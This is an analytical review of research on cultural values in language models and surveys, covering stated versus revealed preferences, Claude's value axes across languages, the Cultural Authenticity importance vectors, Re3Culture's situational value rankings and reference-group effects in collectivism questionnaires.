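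Huang, Qin and colleagues asked four models to pick the action that best expressed a named value, and the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time. They did slightly worse when told to answer as someone who strongly held the value, with the largest drop, 6.6 percentage points, for Gemini on achievement. So the models could usually identify what a value implies, even though their own questionnaire answers poorly predicted which actions they chose by default.

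### How neutral answers change the gap

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show in *Mind the Gap* that the measured gap between models' stated and revealed preferences depends heavily on which answers are permitted. They tested 24 models on 16 values taken from AI companies' own principles, such as truthfulness and privacy. The models stated their preferences by comparing pairs of values in the abstract and revealed them by choosing between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. The researchers ranked the values by each method and calculated the correlation between the rankings.

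| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
| "Equal preference" and "Depends" allowed | Forced choice | Much higher; for Llama 3.1 405B it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 |
| "Equal preference" and "Depends" allowed | "Equal preference" and "Depends" allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

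The explanation is that the rankings excluded neutral replies. In the abstract comparisons, between 48% and 100% of each model's replies were neutral, so allowing neutral replies removed weak preferences and kept the strong ones, which predicted behaviour better. In the dilemmas, many models gave so many neutral replies that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. The near-zero correlations therefore don't show that those models acted against their stated values.

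"Depends" can be a sincere answer. Whether a user should ask his father before accepting a job abroad could reasonably depend on the family's finances, the father's health and what the two have promised each other. A ranking that discards this answer loses the conditions that many people would consider most important. Cultural surveys that force a choice have the same problem, although Mahajan and colleagues did not study cultural values.

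They also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less closely, and did so consistently for Claude models. A developer who finds a gap between a model's stated and revealed values therefore probably can't close it by adding a list of priorities to the prompt.

### Values in real conversations

Conversations with users avoid many of the problems of surveys because nobody has to invent a scenario or limit the answers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* reported on 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample covered three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

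The company began with 3,307 values that Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) had found in earlier conversations for *Values in the Wild*, and merged them into 339. Claude then marked each value as present or absent in every conversation. After controlling for the task, the topic and the values expressed by the user, the researchers looked for values that tended to appear together. This gave four axes:

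| Axis | One end | Other end | Differences between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Accommodating the user's wishes | Warning of risks and preventing harm | Most deference in Arabic, most caution in English |
| Warmth–rigour | Encouragement and positive framing | Accuracy and correction | Most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, most rigour in English and Russian |
| Depth–brevity | Nuance and explanation | Doing only what the user asked | Depth in English, brevity in Arabic |
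| Candour–execution | Admitting errors and uncertainty | A polished, confident result | Candour in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |

Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. They might get different impressions of its quality. The company doesn't know what causes such differences. It suggests that training may be less effective in languages with less data, or that the text available in each language comes from different kinds of writing. It also doesn't know to what extent users want these differences.

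Anthropic was studying its own product, and Claude did the labelling. The company checked the results against its staff's impressions and users' comments, which agreed about the character of the three models. But neither source independently measures the differences between languages. Claude might, for instance, label a routine polite phrase in Hindi as warmth when a Hindi speaker would barely notice it. Speakers of each language could test this by labelling a sample of the conversations themselves.

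The four axes also capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. They mostly describe its manner as an assistant, while the World Values Survey asks about matters such as God, divorce and trust. A model's tone can change with the language while its opinions stay much the same. Claude could be warmer in Arabic, for example, and still give the same advice about leaving home. These results are therefore compatible with Durmus and colleagues' earlier finding that translating survey questions did not bring a model's opinions closest to those of the language's speakers.

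### Missing knowledge, no fixed outlook, or a poor instrument?

When a model's survey answers don't match those of a country's people, researchers can draw three conclusions. The model may lack knowledge of the culture. It may have the knowledge but no fixed outlook of its own, so its answers depend on the situation. Or the survey may be a poor measure of either the model's knowledge or its outlook.

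A general lack of knowledge is the least convincing explanation. Models can usually recognise which action expresses a value, and Wedgwood and colleagues found that asking models to forecast a country's answers improved the match for all four they tested. But the knowledge is uneven. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested greatly overestimated how many Russians disapprove of sex outside marriage, and reordering the options would not correct that error.

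If a model's answers change with the order of the options or a space before a letter, the survey is clearly flawed, since neither detail has anything to do with culture. Averaging over many versions of a question reduces this error. The changes that remain, such as those between assigned roles, are better evidence that the model has no single outlook. Even then, its answers need not be arbitrary. People also speak differently to an employer than to a friend, and the stable rankings in GYROval suggest that some tendencies persist across situations.

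Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by asking a model two versions of each question, one about the share of Jordanians who hold an opinion and one about the model's own view, and varying the format and wording of both in the same way. If the estimates stayed accurate while the model's own answers changed, missing knowledge could not be the reason. If both changed when only the format was varied, the format would be the first thing to fix.

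The two problems need different remedies. More Jordanian text in training could help a model that can't describe what a Jordanian father would expect of a son with a job offer abroad, but it would do little if the model can already describe those expectations accurately and leaves them out when the son asks for advice.

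## What people say matters in their culture, and what models describe

Survey probing can show a model's position only on topics the questionnaire's designers chose. Two studies led by Erin MacMurray van Liemt, a researcher at Google, instead began by asking people to say in their own words what mattered in their culture. The first is a global survey about culture and generative AI. *Cultural Authenticity*, which followed a month later, judges language models' descriptions of countries against some of the survey's replies.

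### A survey in thirteen countries

*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports on an online survey of 5,629 people, carried out between September 2024 and January 2025 with quotas for age and gender. Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the US each had between 302 and 533 respondents, but Cameroon had only 56. The researchers acknowledge that an online survey probably over-represents people comfortable with technology. In both India and Nigeria, 48% of respondents called themselves "quite familiar" with generative AI, compared with 9% in Japan.

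One open question asked respondents what "culture" meant to them. They most often mentioned customs and social practices. A Nigerian described culture as "the total way of life of a group of people", and a Cameroonian as attitudes that pass from one generation to the next without questioning. Europeans tended to add music, art, literature and history, while people in Asian countries used words such as "nation", "ancestors" and "heritage".

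In answer to another open question, respondents listed the "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they considered most important in their own culture. Many named particular things, such as the Eiffel Tower, the Brandenburg Gate, feijoada (a Brazilian bean stew) or the Osun-Osogbo festival in Nigeria.

Respondents also chose from a list the social identities that mattered to them. About 48% chose "religion or tradition", 39% family, 36% nationality and 34% ethnicity or tribe. Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues conclude that AI developers pay too much attention to geography and too little to religion and tradition. But because these were a single option, it is unclear how many people had religion in mind. Pew Research Center's *What makes someone 'truly' belong in a country?* covers 36 countries and treats the two separately. Majorities around the world considered following local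 customs and traditions at least somewhat important to belonging, while membership of the main historical religion ranked last of the four factors. National belonging differs from personal identity, but the contrast suggests that "tradition" may have attracted many of the 48%.

### What respondents expected of AI

About half of the respondents had mixed feelings about whether generative AI can represent identity and culture. They saw inaccurate information as the main danger, whether or not they knew the technology well, and considered a wrong result more harmful than no result.

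The survey also asked whether any aspects of the respondent's culture should "NEVER be represented in generative AI tools". About a third of respondents said yes, ranging from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon. In eight of the 13 countries, more people said no than yes. In Nigeria, for example, 45% said no and 34% said yes. Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues nevertheless call the result "a significant global consensus" that some areas of culture should be off limits to AI.

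Those who said yes gave very different examples. A Nigerian wrote "prayers", an Indonesian mentioned massacres, and a German wanted no images of people at all because there are so many fakes. Some people objected to how a subject was shown rather than to the subject itself. A Brazilian opposed showing samba and Carnival commercially and out of context, and an Indian wrote "Stereotypical representations of my country". A model could satisfy both by describing the subject well. The researchers still propose that models refuse to produce some prayers, sacred rituals and depictions of the divine, and that how readily they refuse should depend on the user's location. In Nigeria, that could impose one minority's wish on everyone else.

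One respondent in the Emirates, presumably one of the country's many foreign residents, named the pyramids and other Egyptian monuments. The culture people call their own can differ from that of the country they live in.

### Turning answers into importance vectors

*Cultural Authenticity*, by MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues, uses the replies about important artifacts, practices and attributes from nine of the 13 countries. It leaves out Cameroon, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and the US.

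They sorted the replies into eleven facets of culture, adapted from *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026). That framework divides culture into what people make, how they behave, and what they know and value. Its broad architecture category includes markets, landmarks, schools, parks and places of worship.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the replies, and the researchers judged 97% of its labels correct in a sample of 258. They had instructed it to choose the one category that best described each reply. The paper prints examples with up to four labels, but its percentages correspond to one label per person. In Japan, for instance, the published 55.63% for architecture equals 178 of 320 respondents. The French respondent who listed bread, wine, berets and a grumbling tone of voice therefore counted towards only one facet.

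A country's *importance vector* is its list of shares. Averaged over the nine countries, with 2.9% of replies labelled "other", the shares were:

| Facet | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and physical spaces | 45.2% | Japan, 55.6% | Brazil, 31.7% |
| Social practices and customs | 14.2% | Indonesia, 21.3% | Italy, 6.6% |
| Cuisine | 7.2% | France, 14.3% | India, 1.4% |
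| Values, norms, beliefs and morality | 6.7% | Brazil, 11.6% | Mexico, 2.0% |
| Communication | 6.2% | South Korea, 13.7% | India, 0.6% |
| Performance and art | 5.9% | Italy, 12.1% | Japan, 2.2% |
| Important figures | 3.4% | South Korea, 6.7% | India, 1.2% |
| Religious rituals | 3.4% | India, 9.9% | South Korea, 0.8% |
| Events | 2.9% | Brazil, 7.5% | South Korea, 0.2% |
| Fashion and style | 1.5% | Indonesia, 6.2% | Brazil, 0% |
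| Sports | 0.5% | Brazil, 2.4% | Four countries, 0% |

Architecture came first in every country. These shares measure how many people's replies centred on a facet, which is only a rough guide to how much each person cares about it. Someone may think of the Colosseum first and still care far more about their family.

### Turning descriptions into representation vectors

The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku describe the same nine countries. They took five questions from earlier research on how models portray places, such as "Can you describe" followed by the country's name. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to help write 17 versions of each question with different grammar and purposes, making 85 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, at different levels of randomness, giving 425 responses per country from each model.

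Gemini 2.5 Pro also read each response and marked every facet that it mentioned. If $n_j$ is the number of responses that mention facet $j$, the model's *representation vector* for that country gives the facet the share

$$\hat v_j = \frac{n_j}{\sum_k n_k}$$

The researchers compared the two vectors in three ways. The Pearson correlation shows whether the model gives larger shares to the facets that people named more often. Cosine similarity measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction, and is 1 when the shares are in identical proportions. The mean squared error averages the squared differences between shares, so a few large gaps count heavily.

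Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest alignment throughout. GPT-4o did best for France, Italy and Mexico, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best for the other six countries. Gemini's lead deserves some caution because the same model helped write the prompts and marked all the responses, including its own.

### Does alignment fall with distance from the US?

For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, alignment was lower for countries culturally further from the US. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant trend. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues measured cultural distance with an index that the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues developed. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* explains that the index is calculated from answers to the World Values Survey. It therefore measures differences in values and beliefs, and a large distance does not necessarily mean a different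 interest in food or buildings.

Other evidence makes a pull towards the US plausible. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, GPT-5's default answers to Hofstede's values questionnaire were 87 points from the American scores and 187 to 255 points from those of the other five countries. But those were the model's own answers, given with no country in the prompt, whereas every prompt in *Cultural Authenticity* named a country.

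The trend also rests on only nine countries, and how people's answers were distributed could have produced part of it. A model with no knowledge of any country, which gave all eleven facets equal weight, would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 for Brazil, 0.68 for France and 0.63 for Germany, but 0.54 for India and 0.50 for Japan. The first three scores would be higher because replies from those countries were less concentrated on buildings. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because such a model would do as badly for Italy as for India, and Gemini showed no trend with the same human data.

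### Did the question favour buildings?

The survey question listed "artifacts" before practices and other attributes, which may have led people to think of physical things. When the same survey asked what culture means, without using that word, people mentioned customs most often. The two results don't strictly conflict, since a person can define culture as a way of life and still choose a temple as its finest product.

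The identity list gives another reason for doubt. Across all 13 countries, 39% of respondents picked family from the list. In the nine countries that *Cultural Authenticity* used, only 6.7% of replies to the open question were labelled as values, norms, beliefs and morality, the category given to a Brazilian's reply of "Family, education, financial difficulty". The two figures would differ anyway, because people could pick several identities but each reply got only one label. Even so, a reader who saw only the open replies could conclude that family hardly mattered to these people.

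A survey with different wording also got different answers. For the Pew Research Center report *What Makes People Proud of Their Country?*, Silver, Clancy and colleagues (2026) asked 33,486 people in 25 countries, including all nine in *Cultural Authenticity*, to answer that question in their own words. In Japan, 41% mentioned the Japanese people, whom they described as hardworking, respectful and sincere, and 15% mentioned arts and culture, a category that includes architecture, customs and traditions. Even in Italy, where arts and culture came up most, 38% mentioned them, whereas half of the Italian replies in *Cultural Authenticity* were about architecture alone. Pride in a country is a broader subject than culture and invites answers about government and the economy, but the replies show that people asked what they value about their country don't always think of its buildings.

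The labels probably raised the figure for architecture too. One Japanese respondent wrote "Shrines and temples", and an Indian named the Ram Mandir, the Hindu temple in Ayodhya built at what Hindus believe is the god Rama's birthplace. *Cultural Authenticity* classes both as architecture. In the earlier study, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues treated mentions of temples as evidence of how much religion matters to people. If a third of the architecture replies in India were about worship, religion would overtake customs as the second-largest category there.

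The categories used to label people's replies did not include history, although the instructions for marking the models' descriptions did. The reply "Berlin wall" was labelled as architecture, but most Germans who name the Wall are probably thinking of its history.

### Short replies and long descriptions

*Cultural Authenticity* reports that all three models gave an "over-saturated" picture of culture, covering everything as an encyclopedia would. The prompts encouraged this. Sixteen of the 85 asked the model for "everything", and only 18 mentioned culture. The rest asked for a general description of the country or content about it. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that real users make such requests, for instance when they plan a trip.

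The scoring flattened the descriptions further. A response with eight paragraphs on temples and one sentence on sumo got one mark for architecture and one for sports. If every response touched on all eleven facets, each facet's share would be 9%, whatever the model had emphasised. Suppose a model wrote mainly about architecture in 56% of its descriptions of Japan, matching the Japanese replies, but mentioned all eleven facets in every description. Its vector would still be flat, and the study would report poor alignment.

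No full description could have matched people's answers under this rule. A facet that appears in every response has a share of 1 divided by the average number of facets per response. To reach Japan's 56% for architecture, a model would have to mention fewer than two facets per response on average, which is hardly possible when someone asks it to describe Japan as fully as it can.

MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues acknowledge that counting mentions may miss how much emphasis each facet receives. For a fairer comparison, researchers could ask the models the same survey question, limit their answers to a sentence or two and apply the one-label rule. They could also keep the long descriptions and measure how many words each facet gets or which facet comes first. The short answers would test whether a model can predict what people say, while the long descriptions would be closer to what a user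 reads.

Whether a description should follow people's priorities so closely is also debatable. A pupil writing about Japan would be poorly served by an essay that was more than half about buildings, even if most Japanese people had named a building. Priorities matter more when there is room for only a few things, as in a short summary or a single illustration.

### Why the models' errors look alike

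The three models in the study made similar errors. For each model, the researchers subtracted people's share from the model's share for every facet and country, which gave 99 differences. These differences were closely correlated between models, at 0.971, 0.977 and 0.968 for the three pairs. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the training data that all the models share, and conclude that switching models would do almost nothing to correct it.

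But flat profiles would produce nearly the same result. Architecture's share in Japan is 0.56, so any model that gives it about 0.09 is too low by about 0.47. Every model with a flat profile makes this error, and similar ones for the other eight countries, because the same human figures are subtracted from each model's figures.

A short calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that each model's share for a facet is one eleventh plus a random deviation with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the deviations of different models are unrelated. If $\operatorname{Var}(v)$ is the variance of people's 99 shares, the expected correlation between two models' errors is

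$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(v)}{\operatorname{Var}(v) + \sigma^2}$$

People's shares have a standard deviation of about 12.6 percentage points. If each model's shares deviate from people's by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation between two models is $158.8/(158.8 + 4)$, or about 0.975. Three models with unrelated deviations could therefore have produced the published figures.

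The models may still share a bias. They probably learned from much of the same web text, and the larger models in the study by Mazeika and colleagues also had similar preferences. But a correlation of 0.97 would be expected with or without such a bias. The researchers could test for one by subtracting each model's average profile and checking whether the remaining differences between countries agree across models. If all three models overstated food in Mexico and understated it in Germany, for example, the scoring rule would not explain it.

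The results for single facets weakly suggest that the models do differ. The correlation for events, such as festivals and weddings, was only 0.35, compared with an average of 0.82 across facets. Here too, all three models' errors are calculated using the same figures from people, so a low correlation is more informative than a high one.

### Do models neglect people's values?

According to the abstract of *Cultural Authenticity*, models give too much weight to some cultural markers while neglecting "deep-seated social and value-based priorities". The paper's discussion section compares the models to tourists who notice only what is exotic or easy to consume.

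The table of human replies fits this poorly. Values, norms, beliefs and morality received 6.7% of the replies on average, less than the 9% they would receive if every facet were mentioned equally. The share was above 9% only in Brazil, India and South Korea. In the other six countries, a model that mentioned every facet equally would give values more weight than people did. The paper describes the models as giving too much weight to every facet, including values. That cannot be literally true, because the models' shares and people's shares add up to the same total. The impression may come from the scaling of the charts.

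Customs support the claim better, since people gave them 14.2%, well above an equal share. But the discussion lists social practices, with religious rituals and fashion, among the exotic facets that the models overemphasise. It is hard to see how models could both neglect people's social priorities and overemphasise their customs.

The replies also show nearly the opposite of what the comparison with tourists implies. When asked what they considered most important, respondents named the Eiffel Tower, the Colosseum and Borobudur, a Buddhist temple in Indonesia, all among the most visited sights in their countries. Either locals and tourists admire many of the same things, or the question prompted respondents to answer as they would to a visitor. In the second case, the survey would have missed the private priorities the researchers hoped to find, so it couldn't show whether models miss them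 too.

### Differences between countries

The differences between countries are more trustworthy than the ranking of facets because the wording and labelling rules were the same everywhere, although translation could still have changed what the question suggested. For example, the gap between France and India on food is far too large to be due to chance. France, Mexico and Italy had the three highest shares for food, and Silver and colleagues also found people in these countries especially likely to mention it, at 15%, 15% and 18%. Because the two surveys used different questions and samples, a developer can be fairly confident that food has an unusual place in how people there see their country.

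These differences would also make a better test for models. A model that reflects local priorities should mention food more often for France than for India, and communication more often for South Korea than for Mexico, regardless of how long its responses are. The correlations in *Cultural Authenticity* do not separate this ability from the models' general tendency to mention everything.

In an earlier study, *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities and paid people to mark the themes in each one. Culture, which covered subjects such as art, architecture and museums, appeared most often in descriptions of European and North American cities. Only 21% of the descriptions of African cities included it. Descriptions of African cities were the most likely to mention the economy, though only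 20% did.

The study again scored by presence or absence, but it compared places and used short descriptions, so the long-answer problem does not arise. However, it had no data on what residents consider important. An economic description of Lagos might suit many people there, and in the Pew survey Nigerians mentioned natural resources such as oil unusually often as a source of pride.

In a second test, Qadri and colleagues asked for a city to visit, given an interest such as art, museums or spirituality. None of the 280 responses recommended a city in West, East or Central Africa, and every recommendation in Northern Europe was London. *Cultural Authenticity* did not include the global survey's 410 replies from Nigeria, which would have allowed a comparison between the priorities of people in a West African country and a model's description of it.

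## How people rank values in concrete situations

Researchers usually treat people's survey answers as the standard a model should match. But a survey in which Koreans call both tradition and independence "important" doesn't show which they think should come first when a father wants his son at home and the son has a job offer abroad. Even a questionnaire that produces a ranking does so in the abstract, and people may rank the same values differently when they have a decision to make.

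Yao and colleagues reanalysed PRISM and found that participants seldom gave values as the reason for a choice. They also collected a new dataset, Re3Culture, to compare the two kinds of ranking in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The abstract reports more than 700 participants, but the figures for the four countries add up to 924.

### Ranking values one situation at a time

Participants first filled in two standard questionnaires, one on Schwartz's ten basic values and one on Hofstede's six dimensions. They then picked a topic, such as family or work, and chose a question about a concrete situation. They could use a question only if they rated it at least 4 out of 5 on three points: its importance to their culture's values, how differently other cultures would judge it, and how likely it was to come up in real life. They selected the values at stake from a list, ranked them, and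 wrote an answer guided by the ranking. They did this twice for each question, first from what they took to be their community's point of view and then from their own. The dataset contains 6,402 of these pairs of answers.

One participant in Singapore considered whether a person should avoid the spotlight. The participant ranked modesty first and rewarding competence second on behalf of the community, but personally ranked competence first and left modesty out.

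Language models narrowed the choice of situations before participants saw them. The researchers gathered questions from chat logs and existing datasets, and GPT-5.2 removed those that had a factual answer or seemed unrealistic. The team also kept a question only if models playing members of different cultures gave answers with different values or reasoning. If the models wrongly portrayed Chinese and Japanese people as agreeing with everyone else about a family conflict, the question was dropped and participants could not show that they disagreed.

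### What a questionnaire predicts

To test the questionnaires, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 assign each value in a participant's ranking to one of Schwartz's ten values. They then took pairs of values that the participant had weighted differently in a situation and checked whether the participant's questionnaire ranked the same value higher. It did about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Questionnaires from people with very different values predicted the rankings less accurately, so a person's own profile carries some information about their rankings, but very little.

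GPT-5.4's sorting may have hidden part of the connection. For example, "Avoiding burdening or inconveniencing others" could count as conformity or as benevolence, and the model had to choose one. But random sorting errors are unlikely to explain a result this weak. If they had made the outcomes of a third of the comparisons random, the questionnaire's accuracy on the rest would still have been only 54.5%. They could have hidden a true accuracy of 70% only by making 85% of the outcomes random.

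The test's design is a more serious limitation. Participants selected about three values per question, and the analysis gave the first a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1. It therefore checked only whether the questionnaire could predict the top value among those the person already considered relevant. A religious person's questionnaire might predict very well that they would select a religious value at all, but the 53% would not reflect that.

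The figure also describes individuals. A country's average profile could predict its average ranking much better, because chance influences on one person's answers largely cancel out in an average over 200 people. The result is a good reason not to infer one user's priorities from a questionnaire, but weaker evidence against using questionnaires to compare communities.

### How the topic changes the order

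The order of values depended heavily on the subject. Averaged over the four countries, these were the shares of the total weight that participants gave to two of Schwartz's values:

| Topic | Conformity | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Law, rights and social justice | 20.1% | 15.3% |
| Personal life choices and life direction | 11.5% | 36.1% |

Training a model to put conformity first for East Asian users would get the order wrong for questions about their own lives, and putting self-direction first would cause the same error for questions about the law. The son with the job offer is facing a question about both his life direction and his family, so neither rule establishes what matters most to people in his position.

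Part of the contrast may come from the lists of values. The researchers collected the values that seven models had named while answering questions, often in the role of a member of one of 22 cultures, and grouped them into 396 short phrases. The most common was "maintaining social harmony and stability". Each question came with up to 12 phrases that models had used in answering it, so a question about choosing a career probably came with several about autonomy. Up to three of these were values that models had named when playing a member of the participant's own culture. If models portray Chinese people as devoted to harmony, Chinese participants were more likely to find harmony on the list. Participants could add their own values, but ticking a listed phrase takes less effort.

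People in all four countries most often chose situations about family, education, work and personal life choices, and less often chose ones about arts and traditions, the environment and religion. But when the global survey asked people in Japan and South Korea what was most important in their culture, the most common replies were about buildings and places. The two results are not directly comparable because the researchers supplied the topics for the situations, but they suggest that people think of different things when asked about their culture's values than when asked about its important artifacts and practices.

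Countries differed only slightly in their choice of broad topics. Religion's share in Singapore was 2.1 percentage points above the four-country average, and family's share in China was 1.3 points above it. Countries differed more in the specific situations they chose within a topic. For example, the four countries chose the topic of arts and traditions about equally often but picked different subjects within it. The analysis did not adjust for differences in which subjects participants in each country were offered.

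### Differences within a culture

Yao and colleagues also compared groups within each country, divided by age, gender, region or ethnicity. They subtracted each person's average rating from their ten Schwartz scores, averaged the results within each group, and measured the distance between groups $G$ and $H$ as

$$D(G,H) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \left|\mu_{G,j} - \mu_{H,j}\right|$$

where $\mu_{G,j}$ is group $G$'s average score for value $j$. On questionnaires scored from 0 to 5, groups within a culture were 0.306 points apart and the four cultures 0.354.

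Small groups differ more by chance, which probably raised the first figure. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, two groups of 20 people drawn from the same population will differ by about 0.25 points on a typical value, while two groups of 200 will differ by only about 0.08. Still, random samples of participants resembled their country's full sample more closely than single demographic groups did, which suggests that some of the differences between groups are real. China, Japan and South Korea share a Confucian heritage, which probably kept the second figure low. Comparing South Korea with Brazil or Nigeria might well give a larger distance.

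These results make it important who was sampled, and the participants were not representative of their countries. Local annotation firms recruited people who were at least somewhat familiar with language models, and the researchers aimed to include many kinds of people rather than to match national proportions. The sample therefore excludes people who knew nothing about language models, and their priorities may differ from the participants'.

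### Personal values and community expectations

People's own values can differ from those they believe their community holds. Most people in a town may think a son should take a job abroad, yet believe their neighbours expect him to stay. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can sustain a norm after most people have privately rejected it. Researchers surveying the town would find support for leaving if they asked about personal values, but for staying if they asked about perceived norms.

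Participants answered the questionnaires both for themselves and about their community, and the two sets of profiles were similar but not the same. Yao and colleagues consider the personal answers more direct evidence of what community members endorse. Descriptions of the community may exaggerate its most visible norms, repeat stereotypes, or lag behind changes in what people privately think. But the son might need both kinds of information, because his relatives' expectations will affect what happens if he leaves.

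The quality checks make the gap between personal and community answers harder to measure in the concrete situations. Reviewers sent work back if a participant's two answers were highly similar more than 80% of the time, so someone who shared their community's outlook had to revise honest answers. Reviewers could also return a community answer that they thought represented only a very small minority. Neither rule applied to the questionnaires, so the gap found there is more trustworthy.

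The team then used language models to simulate the participants. They tested general models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4-pro, models from Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and versions of a Qwen model they had fine-tuned on cultural data. Telling a model which culture to represent brought its questionnaire answers closer to those of the participants, but random subsets of real participants still matched the full sample better. That comparison favours the subsets because their members also belong to the full sample. The simulated participants were also more alike than the real ones.

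In nearly all the cultures, the simulations came closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what they valued themselves. This seems to have been true even when the prompt described one participant and asked for that person's own view, rather than for values "widely shared" in the country. Yao and colleagues suggest that models reproduce widely visible accounts of a culture more easily than the full range of its members' priorities. The simulations also matched people aged 18 to 44 better than older people. Role-play brought the general models closer to people's answers to Hofstede's questionnaire, but not consistently closer to their rankings in concrete situations.

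### The same answer for different reasons

A participant in Singapore and another in China wrote that media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant in Singapore listed one value, sharing only accurate and verified information. The participant in China put public safety and social order first, and holding large platforms accountable for harm second.

They might disagree if the facts were different. If a newspaper had a true report that could cause panic, concern for accuracy would give it no reason to withhold the report, but concern for public order might. A model that learned only the shared conclusion could not predict this disagreement.

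The example involves one person from each country, so it does not show that people in Singapore care about accuracy and people in China about order. Two participants within Singapore also agreed on a judgement but had different priorities. Both said that neighbours should not pressure one another to set their air conditioning to 25°C in a heatwave, but one gave priority to educating people with facts and using resources wisely, and the other to people's freedom to choose how they live. Yao and colleagues present these pairs as illustrations and don't estimate how common such pairs are.

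A full written answer often doesn't show how its writer ranked the values behind it. A language model judged 95.3% of the answers consistent with the values their writers had selected, but it found the writer's order of priority in only 34.9%. When the researchers swapped the top two values and left the answers unchanged, the model still judged 84.5% consistent.

### "Winning is everything"

Comparisons between countries are also difficult because people may use different standards when they rate how far they agree with a statement. This has been a problem for decades in research on collectivism, the tendency of a culture to put relationships and obligations to the group above personal wishes. Psychologists generally expect more collectivism in East Asia than in the West. But *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 76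 studies in which the standard questionnaires did no better than chance at finding that difference.

The psychologist Thomas Talhelm and colleagues took up the puzzle in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *Defining collectivism as duties in relationships rather than generalized warmth improves predictive validity in 100 cultures*. They had cultural psychologists predict whether Chinese or American respondents would agree more with various statements. Rutar (2026), in *Westerners are warm fuzzy collectivists, not competitive egoists*, gives the results for two of them, on a scale from 1 to 7:

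| Statement | China | US | What most psychologists predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Winning is everything" | 3.5 | 2.3 | More agreement in the US |
| "My relationships with others are more important than my own accomplishments" | 3.7 | 4.6 | More agreement in China |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so Chinese respondents on average leaned against the statement about winning, only less firmly than Americans did.

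Rutar concludes that the experts are wrong about the two cultures, and some evidence does not depend on these two statements. Talhelm's earlier essay for the Association for Psychological Science, *Why Your Understanding of Collectivism Is Probably Wrong*, describes an experiment in which people in China were more vigilant than Americans towards members of their own group, such as an eager coworker. *Individualism–Collectivism*, by Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues, presents a new index for 102 countries and territories. Vignoles says in the University of Sussex's *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* that people in individualist societies are "if anything less self-centred". If so, the psychologists may have mistaken individualism for selfishness.

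Alternatively, the experts could be right about what people prioritise, and agreement with such statements could be a poor measure of it.

### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

In *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002), Heine, Lehman and colleagues give a reason for distrusting such answers. They argue that people judge themselves against others in their own culture, which is called the reference-group effect. A Japanese respondent who is less devoted to family than the neighbours may report low devotion, even if most Canadians would find it high.

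Experts agreed that East Asians were more collectivistic than North Americans, but Heine and colleagues did not find this pattern in people's ratings of their own traits and attitudes. The expected difference grew when the researchers changed the group people compared themselves with. Differences between people from different cultural backgrounds were also larger when they lived in the same country than when they lived in different countries, as would be expected if people in the same place judge themselves by a shared standard.

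The first of these findings cannot show which of the two readings is correct, because it depends on the experts being right. The second is also open to doubt, because Canadians who have to compare themselves with Japanese people may rely on the same stereotype as the experts. The third is the best evidence, although immigrants and their children may differ from people in the country their family left.

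*What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* (2008) found that behavioural and demographic signs of a country's conscientiousness correlated strongly with its reputation for conscientiousness, but not with its people's ratings of themselves. This supports trusting reputations over self-reports. But people may form their impression of a country from the same visible signs, in which case the agreement would be weaker evidence that the reputation is accurate.

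The reference-group effect explains a missing difference more easily than a reversed one. As a simple model, suppose a person's answer is their true position minus a fraction $k$ of what they believe to be the average position in their country, with $k$ between 0 and 1. The gap between the average answers in China and the US is then

$$(m_C - m_U) - k\,(p_C - p_U)$$

where $m$ is a country's true average and $p$ is the average that its people perceive. If people perceive their own country correctly, the gap becomes $(1-k)(m_C - m_U)$. Comparing themselves with their neighbours can shrink the true difference to nothing, but it cannot reverse it.

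The reference-group effect can reverse a difference between countries only if people misjudge their neighbours. Suppose Americans really value winning half a point more than Chinese people do. The perceived difference would have to be at least 1.7 points, more than three times the true one, to produce the observed gap of 1.2 points in the other direction. Perceived and personal values did differ in Re3Culture, so some misjudgment is plausible, but this would be a large one. The effect is therefore a reasonable explanation for the many surveys that found no difference, but it doesn't explain the answers about winning well.

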